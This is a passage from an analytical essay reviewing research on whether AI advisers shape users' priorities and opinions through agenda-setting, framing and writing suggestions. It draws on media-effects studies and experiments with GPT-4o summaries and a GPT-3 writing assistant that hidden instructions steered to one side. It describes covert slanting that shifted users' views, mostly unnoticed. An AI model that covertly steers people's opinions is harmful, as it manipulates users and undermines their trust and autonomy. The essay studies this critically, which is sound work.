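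| Problem | Importance relative to prediction, viewers of added stories | Importance relative to prediction, the other two groups | Correlation with overall rating of the president, added stories | Same correlation, no stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | +0.76 | −0.34 and −0.44 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Pollution | +1.53 | −0.71 and −0.23 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Inflation | +0.11 | −0.11 and −0.06 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

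Defence and pollution became more important to the people who saw stories about them. Inflation did not, probably because participants had rated it an average of 18.5 out of 20 before seeing any stories, which left hardly any room for it to rise.

The two right-hand columns show the test of priming. Participants also rated how well Jimmy Carter, who had just lost the presidency, had handled each problem and how well he had done overall. If stories about defence lead people to judge a president by his record on defence, the two ratings should correlate more strongly among people who saw those stories. The correlation roughly measures the weight on defence in the weighted sum. For all three problems, it was higher among participants who had seen stories about that problem, even for inflation, where the stories had not changed people's view of the problem's importance. The stories had less effect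 on judgments of Carter's competence and almost none on judgments of his integrity, roughly as Iyengar and colleagues had predicted.

The priming results are weaker evidence than they look, because the groups were small. A standard test for the difference between two correlations gives a z of about 2.2 for defence, just above the usual threshold of 2, but less than 1 for pollution and inflation. In the first experiment, stories on defence weakened the link between Carter's defence record and his perceived competence, the opposite of what priming predicts. Iyengar and colleagues called the evidence "considerable, if imperfect". They ran two more experiments soon afterwards and reported further strong support for both effects.

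Another difficulty is that the stories gave viewers reasons to worry about defence, as well as mentioning it. One reported that Soviet conventional forces were superior, and another that new recruits were too poorly educated to use advanced equipment. A viewer who had not known this could reasonably rate the problem as more serious, and that effect is hard to distinguish from persuasion by evidence. Isolating agenda-setting would require stories that raised defence often but gave no new cause for alarm, and a broadcaster would have few of those.

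Participants who remembered more of the stories did not become more concerned than the others, which suggests that facts alone did not cause the rise in concern. Concern rose less among those who silently objected to the stories, for instance by thinking that a report on toxic waste was overdone. The correlation between the number of objections and the rise in concern was −0.40. People who knew more about politics objected more. Iyengar and colleagues concluded that the well informed resist agenda-setting and the politically naive mostly do not.

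The effects were still there a full day after the last broadcast. Iyengar and colleagues think that interval is enough, since the next evening brings another newscast. Their sessions were also more relaxed than most laboratory studies, with people chatting in small groups and paying only sporadic attention. But researchers had still paid them to watch the news, and Simon objects to studies of paid conversations with chatbots for the same reason. In *Messages Received*, Larry Bartels thought laboratory studies had given the most convincing demonstrations of media effects up to then, but he doubted how far they applied outside the laboratory.

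### News at random times

A test outside the laboratory would need news organisations to publish stories at random, which they have good reasons to avoid. King, Schneer and White spent nearly five years persuading outlets to do so for their study, *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017). They recruited 48 American outlets, most of them small, and 33 took part in the main experiment.

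For each trial, King and colleagues chose a broad policy area, such as immigration, climate or education, and two to five outlets that wanted to cover it. The journalists picked a specific subject within that area and wrote their articles as usual. King and colleagues then found two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and randomly chose one for publishing the articles. In the other week, the outlets carried on as normal. Because the week was chosen at random, comparing the two weeks shows the effect of the articles, and an editor's sense of growing public interest in water, for example, could not explain the difference.

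They did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016, with about three extra articles each time, and counted Twitter posts across the whole policy area. On the first day the number of posts rose by 19.4%, and 3,287 more people than usual posted, so the rise did not come only from the same people posting more. Over the week the articles produced 13,166 additional posts, equal to 62.7% of an average day's volume, or 10.4% of the week's. The effect had faded to about zero by the sixth day. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally, as did men and women.

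This answers Simon and Altay's doubt about whether elites lead public concern or follow it, and three articles in small publications were enough to produce a visible change. For comparison, King and colleagues looked at a surprise story in the *New York Times* about fracking and drinking water. Posts about water quality more than tripled that day, but because the story's timing was not random, they could not be sure it was the cause.

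King and colleagues also found that the balance of opinion in the posts moved by 2.3 percentage points in the direction of the articles. They note that this need not mean anyone changed their mind, since people who already agreed may simply have spoken up. The results fit Cohen's claim, with a clear rise in how much people talked about a subject and a small change in what they said about it. However, the two figures are in different units, so we cannot calculate from them how many times larger one effect is than the other.

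The study measured how much people discussed a subject, which only partly indicates how important they think it is. Someone can post about a refugee story and still rank refugees tenth among the country's problems. The effect was also modest. By King and colleagues' own comparison, it was about a hundredth of the Twitter activity over a new episode of the television drama *Scandal*. It was gone within a week, so an outlet would have to keep publishing on a subject to sustain discussion of it.

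### Where agenda-setting is strong

The effect varies a lot with the issue and the audience. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes the evidence as mixed but mostly positive, and strongest for issues that people do not experience directly. For example, a driver knows the price of petrol from buying it, but relies on others to learn about the state of the army or the steel inside a bridge.

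The strength of agenda-setting also differs between countries. Hong Tien Vu and colleagues compared 16 nations on five continents, in research described in *Study shows how media's influence on public opinion varies by country* (University of Kansas, 2018). They found that it varied with people's age, education and political ideology, and with their country's economic development and media freedom. A single figure for the influence of the press, or of an AI adviser, would hide these differences.

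### Rankings and feeds

Newspapers have editors. Search engines and social media feeds select and order material automatically, which makes them a closer precedent for AI advisers.

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported in 2015 that biased search rankings could change how undecided people intended to vote. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) tested the same method on subjects other than elections. They recruited 1,137 Americans for three experiments, excluding people with strong beliefs about the topic. In the first experiment, participants read one short paragraph in favour of artificial intelligence and one against it, gave their opinion, and then had up to 15 minutes to research the topic on a mock Google that listed 30 real web pages, six to a screen. One group saw the pages ranked from most favourable to AI to most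 hostile, another saw the reverse order, and a control group saw favourable and hostile pages alternate. All participants could open any of the pages, and only the order differed between groups.

Before searching, 124 of the 246 people in the two biased groups chose the side that their ranking would favour. Afterwards, 155 did. Epstein and Li report this as a "manipulation power" of 25.0%, because 155 is 25% more than 124. The net gain of 31 people was about one in eight of those in the biased groups, not a quarter. Manipulation power was 30.9% in an experiment on fracking and 17.8% in one on whether people are born gay.

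After the search for information about AI, each of the biased groups differed from the control group by roughly 0.3 standard deviations on an 11-point scale. That is close to the 0.36 that Velez and colleagues got from an openly persuasive conversation about basic income, so changing the order of the pages seems to have had about as much effect as an argument.

The comparison favors rankings, though, because Epstein and Li kept only people without strong views, who on average rated their familiarity with the arguments about AI at about 3 out of 10. The data on AI and fracking date from March 2016. Epstein also led the original research, so the replication isn't independent. In the AI experiment, 38.2% of the people in the biased groups noticed that the results were slanted, so the influence was not entirely hidden. But earlier work by Epstein and Robertson found that noticing the bias did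 not protect people from it, and that the few who noticed it shifted more than the rest.

For agenda-setting, the main limitation is that Epstein and Li asked people what they thought about AI, not how important they thought it was compared with crime or schools. Their experiments show that selection and order can change opinions, which supports the claim about delivery, but they don't show whether selection and order also change priorities.

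Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, did measure policy priorities. X, formerly Twitter, let its users choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed in order of time, and an algorithmic feed, which added posts from other accounts and reordered everything. In the summer of 2023, without X's help, the researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stick to it for about seven weeks. At the end, 4,965 people ranked policy areas by priority and answered questions about current politics.

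Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm gave more priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. On a score from 0 to 1 for how far a person's priorities matched Republican ones, they averaged 0.425, against 0.378 for those who stayed on the chronological feed. The difference of 0.047 (0.11 standard deviations) has a 95% confidence interval from 0.007 to 0.087, so it could be very small. The score moves in steps of a third, so a difference of this size would result if about one user in seven gained one such priority.

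The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. A researcher who had asked only about partisanship would have found no effect, as the wrong-channel argument predicts. But the feed also changed ordinary opinions, about as much as it changed priorities. People who switched to it became more likely to reject the criminal investigations into Donald Trump (by 0.08 standard deviations) and more favourable to the Kremlin's view of the war in Ukraine (by 0.12). An attitude survey on current events would therefore have detected the influence. The study is good evidence that selection has political effects, but weaker evidence that priorities are a separate channel which persuasion research misses.

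Gauthier and colleagues scored the partisan lean of people's priorities, so their result is also not quite agenda-setting in McCombs and Shaw's sense, which would require showing that the issues that took up more of the feed rose in people's rankings. Their data on the feeds cover slant and sources, and come from a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts some participants would see under each setting. The algorithmic feed had more conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1% against 14.6%), more posts from political activists (27.3% against 21.5%) and fewer from news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%).

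Switching the algorithm off had no significant political effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the majority in ways the researchers could not observe. Still, the asymmetry is a reason for caution about studies that remove an influence and find no change. An earlier experiment replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones and found no effect on political attitudes. Many people took this to mean that feeds have little influence, but the algorithm's influence may have persisted after the switch.

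### How an AI adviser could set an agenda

Suppose the transport official from the first section has not yet thought of remote sensors and asks an adviser what the department should do about its ageing bridges this year. The answer sets her agenda in several ways.

It names problems. An answer that opens with the maintenance backlog makes this a question about money, and one that opens with a recent collapse makes it a question about safety. It lists options, perhaps sensors, lower weight limits and a loan for repairs. If closing the two worst bridges isn't on the list, she may never consider it, and no survey of her attitude to closures would reveal why. It cites sources, and if she opens any, she will open those. It also puts the problems, options and sources in an order.

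The evidence from older media supports these possibilities to different degrees. The newscast experiments are most directly relevant to naming problems. Iyengar and colleagues led people to consider defence or pollution more important by showing them about 15 minutes of material over four days, and an official who uses an adviser every day may well read more than that about a subject. The X experiment is relevant to sources, because an automatic system more than halved news organisations' share of the posts people saw. None of the studies discussed here removed an option from a list and checked whether people thought of it themselves.

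Order effects are the hardest to carry over to AI advisers. In Epstein and Li's experiments, people had 15 minutes to look through 30 pages and had to choose where to start. An adviser's answer is usually short enough to read to the end, so being fourth in a list of four may disadvantage an option much less than being on the fifth screen of search results. But a search engine still shows its low-ranked pages to anyone who scrolls, whereas an option that the adviser leaves out doesn't appear at all.

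Agenda-setting does not have to be planned. Iyengar and colleagues saw no political mischief at the television networks, whose editors mostly follow routine and commercial pressure, but they still thought the political consequences were enormous. An adviser that learned from its training material to put cost before safety would also have a consistent emphasis that no one had chosen.

An AI adviser may also have less agenda-setting influence than the evening news. News coverage sets the agenda through repetition, with many stories about one problem over weeks or months. An adviser writes about bridges when someone asks about them, then moves on to a holiday itinerary. It may repeat an emphasis, such as starting with cost, across hundreds of answers on different subjects, but the experiments on newscasts and newspapers do not test whether such a habit affects people as repeated coverage of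 one issue does.

In these studies, people saw newscasts, articles, search results or a feed. None measured which problems mattered most to people after they used an AI adviser. The basic-income trial came close, but it did not measure how important people found the policy. Applying findings about the press to AI advisers is therefore reasoning by analogy. The best-supported part is that choosing what to present, without openly arguing for a position, can affect what people care about. The size of the effect for an adviser is a guess.

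### The user chooses the question

An obvious weak point in the analogy is that a person who consults an adviser chooses the topic, whereas a newspaper reader does not ask to hear about crime. The person consulting the adviser therefore seems to set the agenda, with the adviser only responding to it.

This is largely right for the public agenda that McCombs and Shaw studied. An adviser answering a question about pensions would not normally mention immigration, and users would find it odd if it regularly did. A front page can also direct a whole country's attention to one subject on one morning, while advisers answer millions of separate questions. Supporting the fear that chatbots will decide which issues dominate the next election would therefore require a different kind of evidence from the Chapel Hill study.

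The objection is weaker for open questions, such as what happened in the world today, what the main issues in an election are, or what a new manager should worry about first. Someone who asks such a question wants the adviser to choose the subject, which puts it in a position much like an editor's. How much agenda-setting power advisers have therefore depends a good deal on how often people ask open questions.

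Choosing a subject still leaves open which aspects of it to prioritize. Weaver and colleagues describe how agenda-setting researchers extended their work from issues to attributes, meaning the aspects of an issue or the traits of a candidate that the news makes prominent. This extension brings their work close to research on framing. The official chose bridges as her subject, but she had not decided whether to put cost ahead of safety, or sensors ahead of closures. These narrower priorities may matter more to a decision-maker than the broad ones. She was already going to do something about bridges, but the adviser's answer could affect what she did.

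People who ask a question may even be easier to influence. Researchers on agenda-setting have found larger effects among people with a high need for orientation, meaning that a matter is relevant to them and they are unsure about it. Most people who consult an adviser fit that description, since they would hardly ask about something they already knew or didn't care about. The official's engineers, who know bridges at first hand, are likely to argue back, as the better-informed viewers did in New Haven, but they are also less likely to need the answer. The user's freedom to choose the question therefore weakens the sceptics' case on this point, because the people who choose to ask are the least able to correct the adviser's emphasis.

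The adviser may also soon influence which questions the user asks. Users in the X experiment freely chose which accounts to follow, but the algorithm changed what they chose. Chatbots often end an answer by offering to do something further. If the adviser ends its list by offering to compare three suppliers of bridge sensors, the official may well choose to ask about suppliers next.

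## The case from framing research

The official has settled on bridges as her subject, but her adviser still has to choose how to describe them. It can report the cracks that sensors find, for example, or the cracks they miss. Psychologists and political scientists have run experiments on such choices for more than four decades. They have often found that the description changes people's answers, and have also learned much about when it doesn't.

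### One disease, two descriptions

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave 152 university students a choice between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200 people. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most of the students (72%) chose the certain programme.

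Another 155 students chose between the same programmes, but read about deaths instead of lives saved. Under one programme, 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain programme. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other description. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

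They explained it with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss counts for less than the one before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that saving x lives has a felt value of √x. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth 24.5 ÷ 3, or 8.2, so the certain programme wins. If people count deaths, 400 certain deaths are worth −20, and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths is worth about −16.3, so the gamble wins. The wording has moved the reference point from everyone dying to everyone living. (Prospect theory also adjusts the probabilities, which this example leaves out.)

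An adviser makes similar choices whenever it reports a number. It could tell the official that sensors find 95 cracks in 100 or that they miss 5 in 100, and she might react differently although the facts are the same. This kind of framing is fairly easy to correct, since the adviser can give both figures or the official can work out the other by subtracting. The disease problem also makes it easier for wording to affect choices, because both programmes lead to 400 deaths on average and people have no strong reason to prefer either. Wording would presumably reverse fewer choices when one option is clearly better.

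### One rally, two news stories

*Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997) reports a well-known experiment on emphasis framing, where the descriptions differ in content. Participants saw one of two local news stories about a rally by the Ku Klux Klan, an American white-supremacist group. One story treated the rally as a matter of free speech, and the other as a disruption of public order. People who saw the free-speech story were more tolerant of the Klan. A second experiment, with a simulated electronic news service, had the same result.

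Nelson and colleagues also found that the stories changed how important people thought public order was, but not how readily ideas about free speech or public order came to mind. In the weighted sum, the stories changed the weight of a consideration that people already had in mind. The researchers could still detect this effect because they asked about overall tolerance for the Klan.

Unlike the students in the disease problem, these viewers may have been responding to a good reason they had overlooked. The two stories may also have taught viewers different facts, so part of the effect could come from information rather than emphasis.

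Such cases fit Entman's 1993 definition of framing, which is selecting some aspects of a matter and making them more prominent in a text to favour a particular view of the problem, its causes, its morality or its remedy. The adviser's answer about bridges could favour a view on all four with true statements. It could name rising costs as the problem and an old-fashioned inspection method as the cause, call the expense a waste of public money, and recommend sensors.

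*The Invisible Editorial Layer* gives regulation as an example. An AI system can describe a new rule as a safeguard, emphasizing consumer protection and accountability, or as a burden, emphasizing paperwork and compliance costs. A developer could make one description more likely without ruling out the other. Someone who saw only one answer would have little chance of noticing, because the pattern would appear only across many answers.

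### What weakens a frame

Whether a frame changes opinions depends partly on its source. In *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001), Druckman attributed a story about a Klan rally either to the *New York Times* or to the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid. The frame changed opinions only among readers who thought the story came from the *Times*.

Credibility matters for chatbots too. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about a policy on which they disagreed with most academic economists. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the party they opposed. One version of the warning included a picture of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. ChatGPT changed people's minds across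 topics and parties, but less so when they had read the warning.

That chatbot argued openly for a position, and the warning came just before the conversation. People who consult an adviser about pensions or bridges usually get no warning, and if they don't suspect a slant, they have no reason to discount the advice. Low trust in AI on political news, which the sceptics cite, may therefore protect people less on subjects that don't look political.

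Competition between frames also limits their effect. In most early framing experiments, people heard only one frame, but in politics they usually hear from both sides. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) tested the effect of hearing both, again using a rally by an extremist group. Hearing only about free speech made people more willing to allow the rally, and hearing only about the risk to public safety made them less willing. People who heard about both mostly sided with the value they already cared about more.

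Dennis Chong and Druckman (2007) found that competition doesn't always have this effect. They first had people rate how convincing frames were, then tested strong and weak ones against each other. Two strong frames on opposite sides roughly cancelled out, but a strong frame beat a weak one, even when people saw the weak one more often. In a later study (2010), they separated opposing messages by days or weeks. Most people then gave more weight to the latest message, because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

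These results apply fairly directly to the official. Her adviser's answer includes one sentence about the cracks that sensors miss, among four paragraphs about savings. She has in a sense heard both sides, but that sentence is probably a weak frame and may not help her much. Her engineers could supply a strong frame for the same point. But if they did so last month and she reads the adviser's answer this morning, the answer has the advantage of being more recent.

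*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing. They found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, small effects in the more realistic studies where frames competed, and negligible effects on behaviour. By convention, a Cohen's d of about 0.5 is medium and one of about 0.2 is small, so competition seems to remove roughly half of the effect or somewhat more. They conclude that elites can influence citizens by framing issues, but only within limits.

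Sceptics can reasonably cite this as their best evidence on framing. It shows that framing effects are small in realistic conditions and seldom change what people do. But how far it applies to AI advisers depends on how often users hear a competing frame, and for most questions they ask, there is no rival campaign to supply one.

The finding on behaviour may also carry over poorly to some decisions. Voting or protesting takes effort, so people can change their opinion without changing what they do. But the official has to sign either the order for sensors or the renewal of the engineers' contracts, so acting on her new opinion takes no more effort than acting on the old one.

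### Wikipedia against GPT-4o

All this research concerns frames that people wrote on purpose. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested the frames that an AI system produces by default. They compared an adviser's default with a different source, which the basic-income trial did not do.

They preregistered the experiment and recruited a sample of 1,912 people that matched the American population on several characteristics. Each participant read summaries of two historical events. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was the 1968 protests by the Third World Liberation Front, a group of student organisations that campaigned for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

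The researchers randomly assigned people to read either summaries from Wikipedia or one of three versions written by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. For the default version, they told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it a set of political opinions taken from survey data and had it write from that point of view. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

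After each summary, participants answered questions on related present-day issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to promote social justice. Shu and colleagues scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged the scores across both events.

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | d |
|---|---|---|---|
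| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences from Wikipedia were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. They moved the average just past the halfway mark between two points on the scale, so Shu and colleagues make the effect sound larger than it was when they describe it as a shift from a moderate stance to one that leans towards "somewhat liberal". One reader in ten moving a single step would produce a difference of 0.10. On a bell curve, a d of 0.14 puts the average reader of the default summaries above about 56% of the Wikipedia readers.

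Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, calls the effects modest in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), but adds that they could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. The experiment didn't test this, because it measured opinions only once, right after reading. The effects of repeated slanted answers might add up, come mostly from the first few answers, or fade before the next one.

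The result also has to be read as a comparison with Wikipedia, whose editors select and emphasise too. Because the experiment had no group that read nothing, the data fit equally well with GPT-4o moving readers to the left or with Wikipedia moving them to the right and GPT-4o leaving their views unchanged. The experiment does show that people's opinions depend on which of two accurate sources they use, which is the relevant comparison for someone who has replaced Wikipedia with a chatbot.

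The experiment also cannot separate the effect of emphasis from the effect of information. Two accurate summaries of a strike may contain different facts, and a reader who learns why the workers walked out has information relevant to whether strikes are appropriate. This matters little for estimating how much influence the default has, since choosing facts is part of what a default does, but it matters more for judging whether readers were misled.

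Two events are a narrow base for a general claim about AI advisers, and both involve protest movements that many liberals admire. Shu and colleagues partly addressed this by having GPT-4o summarise a wide range of similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans. GPT-4o tended to give these a liberal framing too, even without the instruction to act as a historian. But they did not test those summaries on readers. GPT-4o is also an old model, and Shu and colleagues say slant may vary between models.

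### An effect overall, but not in any group

Shu and colleagues also split their readers into liberals, moderates and conservatives. The summaries with a deliberate liberal slant moved all three groups to the left by similar amounts (0.21, 0.18 and 0.19 points). The conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservatives, whom they moved 0.17 points to the right. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have conflicted with the model's leaning and so produced less effective texts.

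The default summaries had no significant effect in any of the three groups. A sceptic might conclude that they influenced nobody, and that the overall result is a mistake. But a test can easily detect an effect in a whole sample and miss it in every part, because smaller groups give less precise estimates. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, is for a difference between two averages

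standard error = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where s is the standard deviation and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The published figures imply an s of about 0.75 (0.21 ÷ 0.28). If the four versions had equal numbers of readers, each had 478, and the standard error of the overall difference was about 0.049. The effect of 0.10 is roughly twice that, which is just enough for significance.

Now suppose that a third of the readers belonged to each ideological group, leaving about 159 readers per version in each group. The standard error rises to 0.084, so the same effect is only 1.2 standard errors from zero and isn't significant. On these assumptions, if the default really moved every group by 0.10, a test within any one group would detect the effect only about 22% of the time. All three tests would miss it nearly half the time (0.78³ ≈ 0.47). The real groups were probably unequal, and opinions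 vary less within an ideological group than across the whole sample, but a test within one group could still easily miss a real effect.

The overall effect is also roughly an average of the effects among liberals, moderates and conservatives, so it would be close to zero if the default summaries had no effect in any group. Since Shu and colleagues found a significant overall effect, the summaries influenced readers in at least one group, unless the result was due to chance.

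They also ran a Bayesian test, which somewhat supports the sceptics. The test compares how well the data fit no effect with how well they fit a range of possible effects, and it gave moderate support to no effect in each group. However, the result depends on the range. If the range includes large effects, a small estimate with a wide margin of error will fit zero better than it fits most of the alternatives. The test is good evidence that the default did not have a large effect on any group, but much weaker evidence against an effect of 0.10.

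The larger worry is that the overall result is fragile. On the same rough calculation, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.195, so the true effect could be practically nothing or nearly as large as that of the deliberate liberal slant. A replication with several times as many readers would reduce this uncertainty more than any further analysis of these data.

### A summary among the search results

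Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of emphasis. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed, in random order, four results that emphasised benefits, four that emphasised harms and four that were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written each summary from the results on the page, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

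All the information in the summaries was also in the results, which the control group could read. The summaries still changed attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

| Outcome | Effect of benefit summaries (d) | Effect of harm summaries (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to use it | 0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Policy views | 0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

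Xu and colleagues count their predictions about intentions and policy views as correct because they tested the benefit and harm summaries together. When analysed separately, the benefit summaries had no detectable effect on either outcome. This partly fits the meta-analysis, in which framing affected attitudes more than behaviour, though intending to drink raw milk is not the same as drinking it. Moving the summary to the top of the page strengthened the effect of harm summaries on attitudes, but had no significant effect on intentions or policy views.

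The effect appeared even though four of the results on the page presented the opposing frame. But participants could not click on the results and typically spent less than five minutes on the whole study, so many may have read the summary and only glanced at the list. A single short text that takes one side may well be a stronger frame than a list of results split between the two sides.

Benefit summaries had more effect on people who said they knew little about the subject, which fits the earlier finding that unsure people are easier to influence. This difference is less certain because Xu and colleagues asked about familiarity only after people had seen the page. People who trusted AI more were also more affected on most measures, in line with Druckman's result on credible sources.

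The two experiments found fairly similar effects from deliberate slant. Xu and colleagues' summaries changed attitudes by about 0.25 standard deviations, close to the 0.28 for Shu and colleagues' liberal summaries, though the conservative ones had about half that effect. But Xu and colleagues told the model which side to take, so they did not test a default. Some of their material also contained factual errors, which they corrected with participants afterwards, so the experiment did not test only accurate answers. The evidence that an unprompted slant in accurate text changes opinions therefore comes mainly from the effect of 0.14 standard deviations that Shu and colleagues found.

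### Whether the default has a slant

Readers can only take on a slant that the text contains, and audits of newer systems suggest that a liberal slant is far from universal. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarise news articles and used a single evaluator to score each summary's ideology. The summaries tended to drift towards the political centre. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, was by far the most ideologically expressive model. A result for GPT-4o therefore may not apply to AI advisers in general.

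Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet now offer AI summaries of the page a person is reading. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) covers 41,331 of these summaries and reports that they were broadly accurate and contained less political bias and negative emotion than the original articles. Reading such summaries by default might reduce the total slant in what a person reads if she used to read one partisan newspaper. Whether an adviser's framing makes someone's information more one-sided depends heavily on what she would have read without it.

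Neither audit measured effects on readers, and both tested summaries of a supplied text. When someone asks about the Seattle strike, the model may have to choose the facts itself, which leaves more room for slant. The political centre is also a position, so a summary that removes the anger from a report on a collapsed bridge may be less partisan than the original and still make the collapse seem less serious to readers.

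Some framing by AI systems has no consistent direction. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) used four models, now old, to summarise news interviews and product reviews. Three changed the tone of the source in about 15% of summaries, and the fourth, a small model named Phi-3-mini, did so in 34.5%. In the interview summaries, shifts from neutral to negative were about as common as shifts from negative to neutral. Such errors could change an individual reader's decision, but they would mostly cancel out across a population, so they are weak evidence that an adviser pushes everyone the same way.

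The user's own words also affect the frame. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested models by asking the same political question in different terms, each associated with one side. The answers moved towards the side whose term the question used, and some models reversed their position. Political assumptions built into the question had a larger effect and shifted the answers of all seven models in the main analysis.

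This makes it harder for a default to impose one frame on everybody. A user who asks about a "death tax" and one who asks about an "inheritance tax" may get different answers, each leaning towards the view that user probably already held. Neither has told the adviser which viewpoint to take, and they may not realise that their wording affected the answer. If the official asks her adviser how to replace "outdated yearly inspections", she may get an answer that treats the inspections as outdated, and take it as independent support for what she had assumed.

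## Writing assistants that shift their users' views

So far the official has only read what her adviser wrote. Now she has to write to her minister about the bridges, and her word processor offers to finish her sentences. When she types "Yearly inspections are", it suggests "costly and increasingly out of date". If she accepts those words, the minister will read them as her opinion, and two studies by overlapping teams suggest that she may come to believe them. These studies are the most direct evidence for latent persuasion, because the AI system in them changed people's views by suggesting words to use, without openly arguing.

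### Hidden instructions and a tab key

In the first study, Jakesch and colleagues recruited 1,506 Americans online and showed them a mock Reddit-style discussion about whether social media is good for society. They chose this topic because people could easily discuss it and few had entrenched views. Each participant had to write a reply of at least five sentences. The researchers randomly assigned 507 people to write unaided, 508 to use a writing assistant that favoured social media, and 491 to use one that opposed it.

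The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. When a participant paused, the editor sent the text so far to the model. About a second and a half into the pause, a continuation of at least two sentences began to appear in grey, letter by letter, as if someone were typing. Participants could accept it one word at a time with the tab key, ask for a different suggestion, or keep typing.

A language model continues whatever text it receives, so Jakesch and colleagues steered it by adding text that participants couldn't see. They began the prompt with the discussion question and an instruction to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society, followed by the participant's own words. This worked unless the participant argued strongly for the other side, in which case the model began to continue the participant's argument. The researchers therefore added a second hidden instruction just before the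 participant's latest sentence, asking for one more sentence on why social media is good (or bad).

The second instruction largely solved the problem. Independent judges rated a sample of the suggestions and found that 86% of the complete sentences took the intended side, compared with 62% of the suggestions that only finished a sentence the participant had begun. A slant this persistent took deliberate but easy work, because without it the model tended to agree with writers who had a clear view.

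### From the page to the survey

The judges also labelled the 9,223 sentences in the participants' posts. People who wrote unaided argued that social media is bad in 38% of their sentences and that it is good in 28%. The rest argued both or neither. People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue the assistant's side. The "twice" comes from a logistic regression, so it almost certainly compares odds rather than percentages. Doubling the odds of a favourable sentence raises its share from 28% to about 44%, not 56%. The difference in the posts was 0.5 standard deviations, as worked out in the first section.

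Some of that difference is text the assistant wrote. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences themselves, accepted 11.5% whole from the model, and wrote the remaining quarter jointly with it. About one person in four accepted none of the model's text, and one in ten let it write more than three quarters of the post.

The follow-up survey is a better test of whether people changed their minds. The researchers asked participants, "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?", but not straight after the writing task, so that participants would be less likely to guess what the researchers hoped to find. Of those who had written unaided, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media (d = 0.22). The assistant that opposed social media shifted answers the other way (d = 0.19).

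These effects are less than half as large as the effect on the posts, so much of the change in what people wrote did not extend to their stated beliefs. On a bell curve, a d of 0.22 puts the average user of the favourable assistant above about 59% of the unaided group. This effect is about six times that of eight weeks of hidden argument in the basic-income trial. The comparison is loose because the trial concerned a different subject and measured attitudes over weeks, while Jakesch and colleagues measured them minutes after a single writing task.

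Participants might also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But when Jakesch and colleagues asked what the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on people's opinions.

### How many people noticed

Most participants did not think the assistant was one-sided. Of those it agreed with, 10% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with. More than half of the group it disagreed with still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable, and only 15% of that group said it lacked knowledge or expertise. About a third of the participants it agreed with, and about a fifth of those it disagreed with, thought it had inspired or changed their argument.

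These figures probably overstate how unaware people were. The survey asked whether the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", which is two questions in one. Someone who found them sensible but one-sided could fairly agree. One participant in a later study had meant to write about the benefits of social media but ended up accepting criticisms of it. The participant said the suggestions, however negative, "weren't wrong".

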